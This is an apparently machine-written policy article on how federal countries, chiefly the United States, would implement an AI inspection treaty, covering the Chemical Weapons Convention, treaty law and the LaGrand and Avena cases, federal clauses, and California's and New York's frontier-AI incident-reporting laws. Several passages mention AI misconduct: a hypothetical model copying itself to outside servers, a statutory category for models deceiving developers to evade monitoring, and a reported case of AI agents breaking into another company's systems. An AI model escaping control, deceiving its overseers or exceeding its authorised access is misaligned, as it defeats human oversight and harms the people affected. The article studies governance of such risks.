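# State and Provincial AI Regulators and the Implementation of AI Treaties in Federal Countries

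## What an AI treaty would ask of a federal country

State and provincial AI regulators are public agencies below the national level that have legal duties or powers over companies developing artificial intelligence. The constitutions of federal countries divide the power to make and enforce laws between a central government and smaller units, such as the states of the United States and India, Canadian provinces, German Länder and Swiss cantons. California and New York have enacted laws that require developers of the largest AI models to report serious incidents, while Congress and the White House dispute whether such laws should remain law.

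A treaty binds the country as a whole. An AI treaty with inspections or incident reports would call for each country to name a single national authority to collect declarations, receive inspectors and deal with the treaty organisation. In a federal country, that authority might know less about an AI company than a state agency in California or New York does, and it might have no power to give the company orders. No such treaty is in force, so the best guide to what one would require is the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which international inspectors already enter private factories.

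### Federal countries and divided power

A country is federal when its constitution, rather than an ordinary statute, gives its constituent units their powers. The US Congress, for example, cannot abolish California's legislature. The United Kingdom is not a federation, however much power it devolves, because Parliament could legally repeal the acts that gave Scotland its own parliament.

Constitutions mostly divide power by subject, and the older ones don't mention AI. Trade with foreign countries, defence, crime, contracts, consumer protection and land use may fall to different levels of government, and a single AI company's work can involve all of them. Suppose a developer has its head office in California, trains its models in a data centre two states away and sells to customers everywhere. The federal government controls the export of its technology. The state with the data centre decides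 on building permits. California can regulate how the company reports on its models, and every state where it has customers can apply its own consumer law. The division of power also differs between federations. Criminal law is a federal subject in Canada and mostly a state subject in the United States, so a treaty duty to punish offenders would fall to different levels of government in the two countries.

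A federation needs a rule of priority where both levels of government legislate on the same conduct. In the United States, valid federal law displaces conflicting state law, which lawyers call preemption. Congress can preempt state law expressly, and courts can infer preemption where a company could not obey both laws or where federal law regulates a field so fully that it leaves no room for state law. A federal law can set a floor, which allows stricter state laws, or a ceiling, which displaces them. Preemption does not itself create a federal replacement for the state law it displaces. If Congress displaced a state's reporting law without enacting a federal one, no agency at either level would have a legal right to the reports.

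### The national authority in the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention has been in force since 1997, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, verifies compliance. The convention resembles the AI case in a way most arms control treaties do not, because many of the chemicals it covers have ordinary commercial uses and private companies make them. The OPCW says national measures matter so much partly because verification is intrusive and reaches private chemical enterprises as well as government facilities.

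Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention sets out, in seven paragraphs, what each country must do at home. *Article VII National Implementation Measures*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, reproduces the full text. Each country must prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing anything the convention forbids to the country itself, and must back the prohibition with criminal law. It must extend that criminal law to its own nationals abroad, and must not permit forbidden activity in any place under its control. It must also designate or establish a national authority as "the national focal point for effective liaison", inform the OPCW of the laws and administrative measures it has adopted, keep confidential any information it receives in confidence, and assist the OPCW's staff.

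The national authority acts as the intermediary between companies and the inspectors. A chemical company that handles listed substances above a set quantity reports to its own government. The national authority combines these reports into a declaration for the whole country and sends it to the OPCW in The Hague. The OPCW selects sites from the declarations, and the authority arranges the visits. *Information About the Convention*, from India's national authority (NACWC), describes production facilities as subject both to reporting rules that the country applies and to inspection by the OPCW. The company is not a party to the treaty, so the OPCW raises any discrepancies in its figures with the government.

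India is also a federal country, and a text on the convention in the legal database Indian Kanoon shows why the authority has to be more than a postal address in the capital. The authority has to collect data continuously, against deadlines, from industrial units "scattered all over the country". It also has to be ready for challenge inspections, which can come at short notice and at any facility or location. To do this, it needs legal power over the companies, or over somebody who has that power.

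Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires countries to adopt measures in accordance with their "constitutional processes", but lets them design their national authority as they like. The OPCW describes two designs. A centralised authority handles all implementation itself, while a decentralised one acts as a liaison between the OPCW and the departments that do the work, including customs, the police and the courts. A country with hardly any chemical industry can manage with one or two people in an existing ministry, while one with a large industry may need a separate agency. In the United States, the website on the convention is sponsored by both the State Department's arms control bureau, which deals mainly with foreign governments, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which deals mainly with companies. Congress made the convention's duties enforceable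 against American firms through a 1998 statute.

A country that chooses a liaison office must still meet all its obligations under Article VII. The OPCW's Director-General reports on countries' progress to the organisation's Executive Council, most recently in *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025). The decentralised design assumes that the liaison office works with departments of its own government. Customs, police and industry ministries usually answer to the same cabinet as the liaison office, so a minister who needs a report or a search can ask a colleague for it. A department of a constituent unit, however, answers to a different government, possibly of a different party.

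### AI agreements and proposals as of December 2026

The nearest thing to an AI treaty is the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, which covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the European Union. It opened the convention for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024 (Council of Europe, 2024), and Albania became the 21st signatory in June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The signatories include the United States, Canada and Switzerland, which are all federations.

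A country is bound to carry out a treaty only once it has ratified it. In October 2026, the Dutch government's Treaty Database, under *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, listed one ratification, by the European Union, which has 27 member countries. Council of Europe (2026) dates that ratification to 15 May. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and takes effect on the first day of the month after a further three months have passed, according to alainberset.ch, the website of the organisation's Secretary General. The European Union is not a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification does not count towards those three. The convention is therefore not in force, and if the other four ratifications all came this month, it would take effect on 1 April 2027 at the earliest.

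The convention concerns the effect of AI on rights and democratic institutions. It does not provide for international inspections of companies, and each country can choose how to deal with private firms. According to the declarations in the Treaty Database, Norway will apply the convention's principles and obligations to private actors directly, the European Union will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine has promised "other appropriate measures". The convention also contains a federal clause, which adjusts a federal country's duties to its internal division of powers.

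The United States and China have moved in 2026 towards something narrower and more practical. After a summit in Washington in September, the two governments agreed to set up a communication mechanism for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, as the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the leaders finished without a formal AI agreement. By November the plan for the dialogue included sharing testing methods and a direct alert channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). According to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that month that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed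 that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That agreement does not cover the supervision of AI companies. The leaders plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

Researchers have proposed stronger agreements. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposed a scheme modelled on nuclear safeguards. Governments would first regulate training runs above a threshold of computing power, usually put at 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Companies would notify their government before a large run, describe their security, report large data centres and share safety tests. An International AI Agency would then monitor the national regimes, and countries without a certified regime could not import advanced chips. Belfield argued that this was feasible because only five to ten very large companies would need attention. The scheme assumes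 that each country has one regime to certify. In a federation with several, a gap in one constituent unit's rules could prevent companies in all the others from importing advanced chips.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further and offers annotated treaty language for stopping the development of AI far beyond human ability. It describes its numerical thresholds as guesses and says that in reality the work would likely be divided among several agreements. It also notes that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty left the details of inspection to separate agreements between each country and the International Atomic Energy Agency. This is a useful precedent for federal countries, since a separate agreement could specify which domestic bodies do what. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) addresses the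 related problem of how to check a ban on certain kinds of research. The inspectors it describes are employees of an international verification authority.

How well inspection would work is an open technical question. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes verification by oversight, by proof and by infrastructure, but concedes that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more testing. Enforcement is weaker still. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers a cap on training computation among the NATO countries and China, and assumes pessimistically that no party could switch off another's data centres. Countries would then comply mainly because a violation would damage their reputations. Finke would also let countries withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, on four months' notice.

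### An illustrative treaty

None of these texts is settled enough to test a federal system against. A hypothetical treaty with four duties, simpler than any of the proposals, serves better. No government has proposed it. Under this illustrative treaty, each country must:

1. declare the AI developers, models and sites that the treaty covers;
2. notify the treaty organisation of any loss-of-control incident within 72 hours of the developer's discovery of it;
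3. admit the organisation's inspectors to declared sites;
4. punish violations.

In a loss-of-control incident, an AI system acts outside the control of the people responsible for it, for example by breaking out of the computers meant to contain it.

Declarations, inspections and punishment all have counterparts in the Chemical Weapons Convention. To make declarations, a government must be able to compel companies to disclose what they are training and where. To admit inspectors, it needs a right of entry that holds up when the company objects, and some protection for trade secrets, because inspectors may see information that would be very valuable to competitors. To punish violations, it needs a law that makes them an offence and a prosecutor or agency willing to bring a case.

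Notification has no parallel in Article VII, and it is the duty most affected by the division of powers, because the deadline runs from when the developer learns of an incident. Suppose engineers discover at nine on a Monday morning that a model has copied itself to outside servers. The country must give notice under the treaty by nine on Thursday. State or provincial law gives the company until Wednesday evening to tell the state or provincial regulator, which has no duty to tell anyone else. The company reports on time, and the regulator begins to investigate, as its statute requires. If nobody has told the national government by Thursday morning, the country breaches the treaty even though the company and the regulator have both obeyed the law.

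### Three meanings of "authority"

The Monday incident goes wrong because the word "authority" covers three different jobs. The first is liaison abroad, which includes signing the declaration, taking the call from the treaty organisation and explaining a failure. The second is receiving the companies' reports and having staff who can understand them. The third is compelling a firm through an order, a search, a fine or a prosecution. Article VII requires a single body only for liaison. The convention also requires the other two jobs to be done, but each country can decide who does them.

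In the United States today, different offices would do the three jobs. The State Department normally speaks for the country under treaties. California's law sends incident reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services and leaves penalties to the state's attorney general, and New York has its own arrangements. A federal official could therefore answer for a company's conduct without having seen the report or being able to fine the company.

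Splitting the jobs between bodies can work. The OPCW accepts liaison offices that hold little information and compel nobody, and a specialised regulator close to the companies may understand them better than a foreign ministry would. But the body that holds the information must be able to pass it to the body that answers in time to meet the deadline. It also needs a legal right to do so, since a regulator may have received a report under confidentiality rules that forbid sharing. And when inspectors ask to enter a building, the request must reach somebody who has both the power to open it and a duty to do so. Within one government a minister can usually arrange all this by instruction, but between two governments it takes a statute, an agreement or goodwill.

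National and subnational governments can also have different incentives to comply. If Finke is right that a treaty would be enforced mainly through reputation, a violation damages the reputation of the national government, whose diplomats have to explain it. The subnational regulator that missed the deadline or declined to prosecute suffers no such damage abroad, and its own voters may never hear of the treaty organisation's complaint.

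The planned channel between Washington and Beijing raises the same difficulty on a small scale. Bessent wants each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its models, but public statements had not specified who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Whoever staffs it in Washington will be able to pass on only what an American company, or the agency that received its report, has already told the federal government.

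## Who answers abroad when a state or province breaks a treaty

A country is responsible when one of its states or provinces breaks a treaty. If a California agency held an incident report and never passed it on, the State Department could not use that as a defence to a treaty organisation. A treaty can change this rule for its own members, and several do so through a clause for federal countries.

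### The default rule

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the general rules on performing treaties. Under Article 27, a country may not invoke its internal law, which includes its constitution's division of powers, "as justification for its failure to perform a treaty". The one exception is in Article 46, which lets a country challenge its own consent to a treaty if it joined in manifest violation of a fundamental internal rule on who may conclude treaties. That might help a country whose president skipped a parliamentary vote that the constitution plainly required, but not one that joined properly and then could not get a province to cooperate. Article 29 adds that a treaty binds each party throughout its territory, unless the treaty or other evidence shows a different intention. The United States has signed the convention but never ratified it,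 though it accepts many of the convention's rules as customary law, which binds countries without a treaty.

A further rule, attribution, determines whose acts count as a country's own. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set it out in Article 4 of its 2001 articles on state responsibility, which use "state" to mean a country. Under Article 4, the conduct of any legislative, executive, judicial or other organ is an act of the country, whether the organ belongs to the central government or to "a territorial unit". The commission's commentary extends this to provincial and even local bodies. The articles are not a treaty, but the International Court of Justice has described the rule as customary law. For an AI treaty, the organs would include a state legislature that repeals a reporting law and a state judge who refuses inspectors a warrant.

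The International Law Commission also describes the rule's limits. An official who exceeds or abuses official powers still acts for the country, but one who acts purely privately does not. A country cannot escape responsibility by denying in its own law that an agency is part of the government. It also answers for private bodies when they are using governmental powers given to them by law, so an auditing firm that a state had authorised to inspect AI developers could put the United States in breach. An AI developer ordinarily has no such powers, so if it conceals an incident, the concealment is not an act of the United States.

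The country may still be in breach, because its own duty can depend on what a company does. If a developer tells nobody about an incident, the illustrative treaty's 72-hour deadline still passes and the United States has failed to notify.

### The LaGrand case

Disputes under the 1963 Vienna Convention on Consular Relations over foreigners on death row in the United States show how these rules work when a state holds the power to comply. Article 36 of the convention requires the authorities to tell a detained foreigner without delay that he can have his consulate informed. State and local police make most arrests in the United States, so the federal government relies on officers it does not employ to keep this promise.

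In January 1982, police in Arizona arrested Karl and Walter LaGrand, German nationals who had lived in the United States since early childhood, after a bank manager was murdered during an attempted robbery. An Arizona court sentenced both brothers to death. The authorities did not tell them of their consular rights, and the German consulate learned of the case only in 1992, from the brothers. Federal courts then refused to consider the violation because the brothers had not raised it earlier in the state courts. Arizona executed Karl LaGrand on 24 February 1999.

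Germany applied to the International Court of Justice on the evening of 2 March, the day before Walter LaGrand's execution date. Arizona's clemency board recommended a 60-day reprieve because of the German case, but the governor decided to go ahead with the execution. On 3 March the Court ordered the United States to take "all measures at its disposal" to prevent the execution while the case was pending, and to send the order to the governor. The judges said in their reasoning that carrying out the order fell within her jurisdiction and that she was obliged to act in conformity with the international undertakings of the United States.

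The State Department forwarded the order to the governor without comment. The Solicitor General, who represents the federal government before the US Supreme Court, told the justices that such orders were not binding. The Court rejected Germany's request seven to two, according to the legal website FindLaw, and Arizona executed Walter LaGrand the same day.

When the International Court of Justice gave judgment in 2001, the United States had already admitted and apologised for the failure to inform the brothers. It denied having disobeyed the order, citing the shortage of time and its character as "a federal republic of divided powers". The Court found, by thirteen votes to two, that the United States had breached the order. It accepted that time had been very short, that the order had not required a particular result, and that the United States did not have to exercise powers it did not have.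 But the State Department had sent the order on without even a plea for a temporary stay, the governor had decided not to give effect to it, and the Supreme Court could have granted a stay while it considered the arguments. The Court treated all of them as "competent United States authorities", so the reprieve that only the governor could grant was among the measures at the country's disposal.

The illustrative treaty's duty to notify within 72 hours is stricter than the order in LaGrand because it requires a result, not just effort. The United States would be in breach on Thursday morning even if every federal official had done everything possible.

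Germany did not seek compensation, and the Court left the United States to choose how to prevent a repetition. By then the federal government had distributed some 60,000 brochures and 400,000 pocket cards on consular rights to federal, state and local officials, and was running training programmes. The Court accepted this commitment as sufficient assurance, while noting that no country could guarantee that its officers would never fail again. If they did and a German received a severe sentence, an apology would not be enough, and the United States would have to allow "review and reconsideration" of the conviction and sentence.

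### Avena and Medellín

Mexico brought a larger case in 2003, known as Avena, which eventually covered 52 of its nationals on death row. In March 2004 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had failed to inform 51 of them of their rights. Mexico wanted the convictions and sentences annulled in whole or in part, but the Court instead required American courts to review and reconsider them. The United States could choose the means, although the Court held that clemency proceedings alone would not be enough. However, state courts had handed down the sentences, and state rules restricted late appeals.

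One of the 51 was José Medellín, whom Texas had sentenced to death for the rape and murder of two teenage girls in Houston in 1993. Police had not told him that he could contact the Mexican consulate. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Medellin v. Texas* (2008) recounts the federal response to Avena. On 28 February 2005, President George W. Bush determined that the United States would meet its obligations "by having State courts give effect to the decision". A week later, to prevent more judgments like Avena, the United States gave notice that it was withdrawing from the protocol that had allowed Mexico to bring the case.

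The Texas Court of Criminal Appeals dismissed Medellín's new application under the state's limits on repeat applications, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld that decision in March 2008. No one disputed that Avena bound the United States internationally. But the treaties were not self-executing, meaning that American courts could not enforce the judgment without an implementing statute. Congress could have passed one but did not, and a presidential memorandum could not replace it. Justice John Paul Stevens agreed with the result but urged Texas to comply anyway, since the state's failure to notify the consulate had caused the dispute.

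In July 2008 the International Court of Justice ordered the United States to prevent the execution of Medellín and four other Mexicans while the court considered a further request from Mexico. Texas executed Medellín on 5 August. In January 2009 the court ruled that the United States had breached the July order. Texas executed another of the Avena prisoners, Humberto Leal García, in 2011, after the federal government asked the Supreme Court for a delay so that Congress could consider a bill.

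Oklahoma acted differently under the same judgment. In May 2004 its highest criminal court stayed the execution of Osvaldo Torres and ordered a hearing on the consular violation, and the governor then commuted his sentence to life imprisonment. No federal statute required this. So whether the United States met its duty to Mexico depended partly on which state held the prisoner. If an AI treaty had no implementing statute, a foreign government would similarly depend on whether the state with the developer's head office chose to help.

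A foreign government that won such a case would have limited means of enforcing the judgment. If a country ignores a judgment of the International Court of Justice, the remedy under the United Nations Charter is to refer the matter to the Security Council, where the United States has a veto, as the U.S. Supreme Court pointed out. For a powerful country, the consequences abroad are mostly apologies, lost cases and a weaker position when its own citizens need the same protection.

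### How federal clauses differ

Countries can set a different rule in a treaty by including a federal clause. The International Law Commission treats such a clause as an exception that applies only between the treaty's parties and only to the matters the treaty covers, so a federal clause in an AI treaty would not excuse a breach of any other treaty.

Some treaties rule out any exception for federal countries. Article 50 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a major United Nations human rights treaty, extends the covenant to all parts of federal countries "without any limitations or exceptions". When the United States ratified it in 1992, it added an understanding that state and local governments would implement the covenant in matters under their jurisdiction, and that the federal government would take appropriate measures to that end. The United States presented this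 as a description of who would implement the covenant, not as a reservation excusing it from any duty.

The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a Council of Europe treaty of 2001, allows a limited exception. It requires countries to make certain computer offences crimes, to give investigators certain powers and to help one another's investigations. Under Article 41, a federal country may reserve the right to assume the first two duties, which concern domestic law, in a way consistent with the basic principles of its federal system, as long as it can still provide the international cooperation. It may not use the reservation to exclude or substantially diminish those duties, and overall it must provide broad and effective law enforcement. The United States made this reservation when it ratified the convention in 2006. The exception suited it because federal criminal law generally reaches conduct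 that affects interstate or foreign commerce, which leaves some purely local offences to the states.

The Council of Europe's AI convention has a looser clause. Article 33 lets a federal country reserve the right to assume its obligations consistently with the "fundamental principles" that govern relations between its central government and its constituent units, provided that the convention applies to the central government. Where a provision falls within the units' jurisdiction and the constitution does not oblige them to legislate, the federal government must inform them of it "with its favourable opinion" and encourage them to act, but they need not do so. The clause lacks the Budapest rule against substantially diminishing duties and the Budapest requirement that international cooperation continue.

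According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report on the convention, variations in coverage must rest on the country's constitution or on other fundamental principles and practices on the division of powers. Article 34 requires the country to make the reservation when it signs or ratifies, and permits no other reservations. But no court has automatic jurisdiction to decide whether a federation has interpreted its own constitution too generously. The parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice, and the conference of the parties can only advise.

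A country can also specify the territories to which the AI convention applies, which could let it leave out a state or province. The Council of Europe's explanatory report says that excluding part of a country without a valid reason would be incompatible with the convention's object and purpose. But it gives the existence of different legal systems as an example of a valid reason, and a federation might try to rely on that.

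### The illustrative treaty under three wordings

The effect of these clauses on the illustrative treaty depends on existing federal law. This example assumes that Congress has passed no statute requiring AI developers to report incidents or admit inspectors, and that only state law requires them to report. The treaty might have no federal clause. It might have a best-efforts clause like the second part of Article 33, which requires the federal government to carry out its own part and encourage the states to do the rest. Or it might exempt every matter within state power. In the table, "state power" covers any subject on which states may legislate.

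| Duty | No federal clause | Best-efforts clause | Exemption for matters within state power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declare developers, models and sites | A complete list for the whole country | What federal agencies know, and a request to the states for the rest | Federal projects and sites |
| Notify incidents within 72 hours | Notice of every incident, even if only a state has the report | Notice of incidents known to federal agencies, and encouragement to states to forward their reports | Notice of incidents in federal projects |
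| Admit inspectors | Entry to every declared site | Visas, entry to federal sites, and encouragement to states to open the others | Visas and entry to federal sites |
| Punish violations | Punishment of any violation | Prosecution of federal offences, and encouragement to states to enact and enforce their own | Prosecution of federal offences |

In the Monday incident, a state regulator received a report on Wednesday evening and had no duty to pass it on. Without a federal clause, the United States is in breach on Thursday morning. Under the best-efforts clause, it has a defense if it had already recommended that the states forward their reports. Under the exemption, it owed no notice.

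A best-efforts clause can still have some force. In LaGrand, the Court found it insufficient to forward an order without comment, which suggests how a tribunal might judge the effort. A government required to recommend a measure "with its favourable opinion" could hardly send the text to a governor and tell the courts that it means nothing. Other countries could also ask to see the letters the government had sent. Even so, the treaty organisation would receive the letters without the incident report.

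The clause's effect depends on what counts as a matter within state power. In the United States, Congress can regulate interstate and foreign commerce, which would cover a developer that sells its models nationwide. States can regulate the same developer until Congress displaces their laws. If the clause covers every subject on which states may legislate, it removes most of the treaty's duties, as in the table's last column. If it covers only subjects that the constitution closes to the federal government, it removes very little, because Congress could pass the reporting and inspection laws itself. The best-efforts clause is unclear in the same way. Negotiators would have to define state matters in the text, since each side would otherwise read the clause in its own favour.

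### Arguments for and against federal clauses

The main argument for a federal clause is that federations may not join without one. The Council of Europe gives this reason for Article 33, which it included so that as many countries as possible could take part. It says some federal governments lack the constitutional power to fulfil the obligations themselves, and others cannot require their constituent units to adopt the necessary measures. It cites earlier clauses in treaties on refugees, stateless persons, arbitration and world heritage. Without such a clause, a federal government with limited powers could stay out or make a promise it knew it might break. Several of the largest AI developers have their headquarters in California, so a treaty that kept the United States out would miss many of the companies it was meant to cover. And a treaty that binds only the federal government still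 applies to the border, the armed forces and federal laboratories.

However, the clause gives countries different duties under the same text. A unitary country such as France would owe all four duties of the illustrative treaty in full. Under the exemption for matters within state or provincial power, Canada, where criminal law is federal, would still have to punish violations, while the United States could leave much of that to the states. China, also a unitary country, would have reason to object if it had to open every site while the United States promised only to write to governors.

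The gaps would also be where the developers are. A human rights convention that covers most of a federation still protects most of its people, but an inspection treaty with the same coverage may miss dangerous work at a single undeclared site. Under the broad exemption, the federal government could also reduce its treaty duties by leaving AI to the states, and would take those duties back on if it displaced the states' laws. Other countries' rights would then depend on a domestic dispute in which they had no part.

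The Budapest approach suits an AI treaty better than Article 33 because it protects the duties that other countries rely on directly. The illustrative treaty could let a federal country leave some prosecutions to its constituent units, provided that violations were still punishable everywhere. It could also refuse any exception for declarations, notifications or inspections. Before ratifying, a federation joining on those terms would need a legal right to the units' reports and a way to get inspectors into developers' buildings.

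## What California's and New York's laws let their regulators see and do

If the United States joined an inspection treaty today, its national authority would depend on state law for any mandatory incident reports from AI developers. No federal law requires AI companies to report dangerous incidents when they happen, according to *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (Governor of California, 2026). The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both are mainly disclosure laws. They require developers to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about risk, but developers do not need the state's approval to train or release a model.

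New York's law resembles California's because New York rewrote it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and, on 27 March 2026, an amendment she had negotiated with legislators, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced the original text with one that follows California's closely, in many places word for word.

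### Which developers the laws cover

Both laws apply to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained or begun to train a general-purpose model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The count includes later fine-tuning, so a company can cross the threshold by continuing to train an older model. Belfield's proposal for an international agency used the same 10<sup>26</sup> figure. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

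Large developers have more duties than other developers, and only they face penalties for failing to report incidents. A start-up that trained a model above the threshold before earning much revenue would have to report incidents, but would face no penalty under either act for not doing so. Other countries would have reason to object to this gap, since a model can be dangerous before its developer has any sales.

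The RAISE Act covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York, but that includes almost any model on general sale in the United States. It exempts academic research at accredited colleges and universities in the state. Both laws exclude lawful federal government activity from their definitions of catastrophic risk, and SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. A treaty that covered military models would need another source of reports about them.

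California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the state's definitions. It must consider the thresholds in international standards and follow a federal definition where that suits the purposes of the act. A treaty's threshold could enter California law through these recommendations, but the legislature would have to make the change.

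### What counts as a critical safety incident

Both laws require developers to report a "critical safety incident", and they define it identically. The definition covers four events:

1. unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), or their alteration or theft, if death or bodily injury results;
2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
3. loss of control of a frontier model, if it causes death or bodily injury;
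4. a frontier model's use of deception against its developer to get round controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

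The illustrative treaty is much wider, because it covers any loss of control, whether or not anyone is hurt. If the Monday incident had hurt nobody and caused no catastrophic damage, only the provision on deception could make it reportable in California or New York. The developer would have to decide whether the model had used deception, whether a test had been designed to provoke it, and whether the conduct showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. A model that copied itself through an unguarded connection, without using deception, would probably fall outside the definition. The company would then not have to tell either state, and if it didn't, the national authority would have nothing to pass on.

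In September 2026, California's governor asked officials to consider extending the definition to loss-of-control incidents such as the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems.

### How quickly a developer must report, and to whom

In California, a frontier developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency. In New York, it has 72 hours to report to a new office within the Department of Financial Services, which mainly regulates banks and insurers. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so it can't postpone the deadline by delaying a formal finding.

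Incident reports can be brief. Each state's form must cover the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. Developers may amend a report when they learn more. Members of the public can also submit reports, which the offices may review but don't have to.

Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if the developer learns that a critical safety incident has put people in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The developer must then inform an appropriate authority, which can be any law enforcement or public safety agency with jurisdiction. It might choose the FBI or a city police department, and neither law requires the recipient to alert the state's AI regulator or the federal government. The most urgent information could therefore get no further than a local officer who has never heard of the treaty,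 as happened with the duty to inform foreign prisoners of their rights in the consular cases. In New York, the developer must still report to the new office within 72 hours, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

Suppose the Monday incident did meet the definition but posed no imminent danger. The treaty would require the United States to give notice by nine on Thursday morning. In California, the developer could lawfully wait until the Tuesday of the third week, twelve days after the treaty deadline. In New York, if the engineers had grounds for a reasonable belief at nine on Monday, the company's report would be due at the same time as the country's notice, nine on Thursday. If they needed until Tuesday morning to learn enough, it would be due on Friday. If the treaty deadline is 72 hours, the domestic deadline therefore has to be shorter, perhaps 24 or 48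 hours, so that a state office has time to read the report and send it to Washington.

### What developers publish and what they file

The laws require developers to publish some information, which a treaty organisation could read without asking anyone. Large developers must publish a frontier AI framework, which describes how they identify dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks, use outside assessors, protect model weights and respond to incidents. They must review it every year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification. Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, covering basic facts such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must also summarise their catastrophic risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part.

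Companies can redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must keep the full versions for five years, but neither act gives the regulator an express right to demand them.

The duty to publish a transparency report also begins only when a company makes a model available to others. While a model is in training or used only by the developer's staff, the main source of information is a confidential filing. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. In California the developer can set another reasonable schedule by informing the office in writing, while New York's office must agree to the change. Under both laws, the company summarizes its own assessment, and these provisions give officials no right to the test results behind it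 or to the model.

New York will also keep a register. From January, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the office's costs. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* lists the statement's contents: the company's names, its principal address and New York offices, its major owners and three contact people. The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or the model changes owners. The office will publish a list of the companies that have filed.

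The register comes closer than anything in SB 53 to a treaty declaration, but it identifies companies and not their training runs or data centres, so a treaty inspector could not use it to choose a site. The office might be able to require those details without new legislation, because the statement must contain all the information the office requires and the act lets the office adopt further reporting rules. The act's examples of such rules include reporting information after an incident and sending frameworks to the office. A company might argue in court that requiring a list of data centres goes beyond the safety and transparency purposes the legislature set for these rules.

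Regulators can also learn about risks from employees. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when those staff disclose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The protection applies even if the company has no incident to report. It covers disclosures to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with power to investigate, but the section doesn't mention international organisations. The RAISE Act has no equivalent section, but New York's attorney general has opened an online portal for technology workers who know of dangerous AI development (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

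### Who else may receive a report

For a treaty, the provisions on sharing matter as much as the reporting deadlines. California's law allows the attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services to send incident reports and employees' reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. The list does not include foreign governments or international bodies, so a California official would have no express authority to send a report directly to a treaty organisation.

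The permitted way to share a report abroad is through the federal government. SB 53 sets no conditions on what the federal government does with a report, so the act does not stop a national authority from forwarding it to another country. But the act allows the office to send the report without requiring it to. Before sending one, the office must strongly consider risks to trade secrets, public safety, national security and the developer's cybersecurity, and a cautious official could cite any of these as a reason to delay.

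SB 53 does not expressly let officials send the federal government the quarterly summaries of risks from internal use, and the Office of Emergency Services must limit access to staff with a specific need to know. These summaries are the most useful filing for a treaty on the development of dangerous models, because they cover systems the public has not seen.

New York's rule is broader. Its office may send both incident reports and internal-use summaries to "other governmental entities" at its discretion, and it must consider sending them to the state's attorney general. The RAISE Act does not define "governmental entities", but a federal agency or another state's regulator clearly qualifies. A treaty organisation might also qualify because governments create and run it, though a developer could reasonably argue that the legislature meant only American agencies. Regulations could settle the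 question before an incident occurs. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) argues that the state could share confidential reports with other states through a platform that financial regulators already use.

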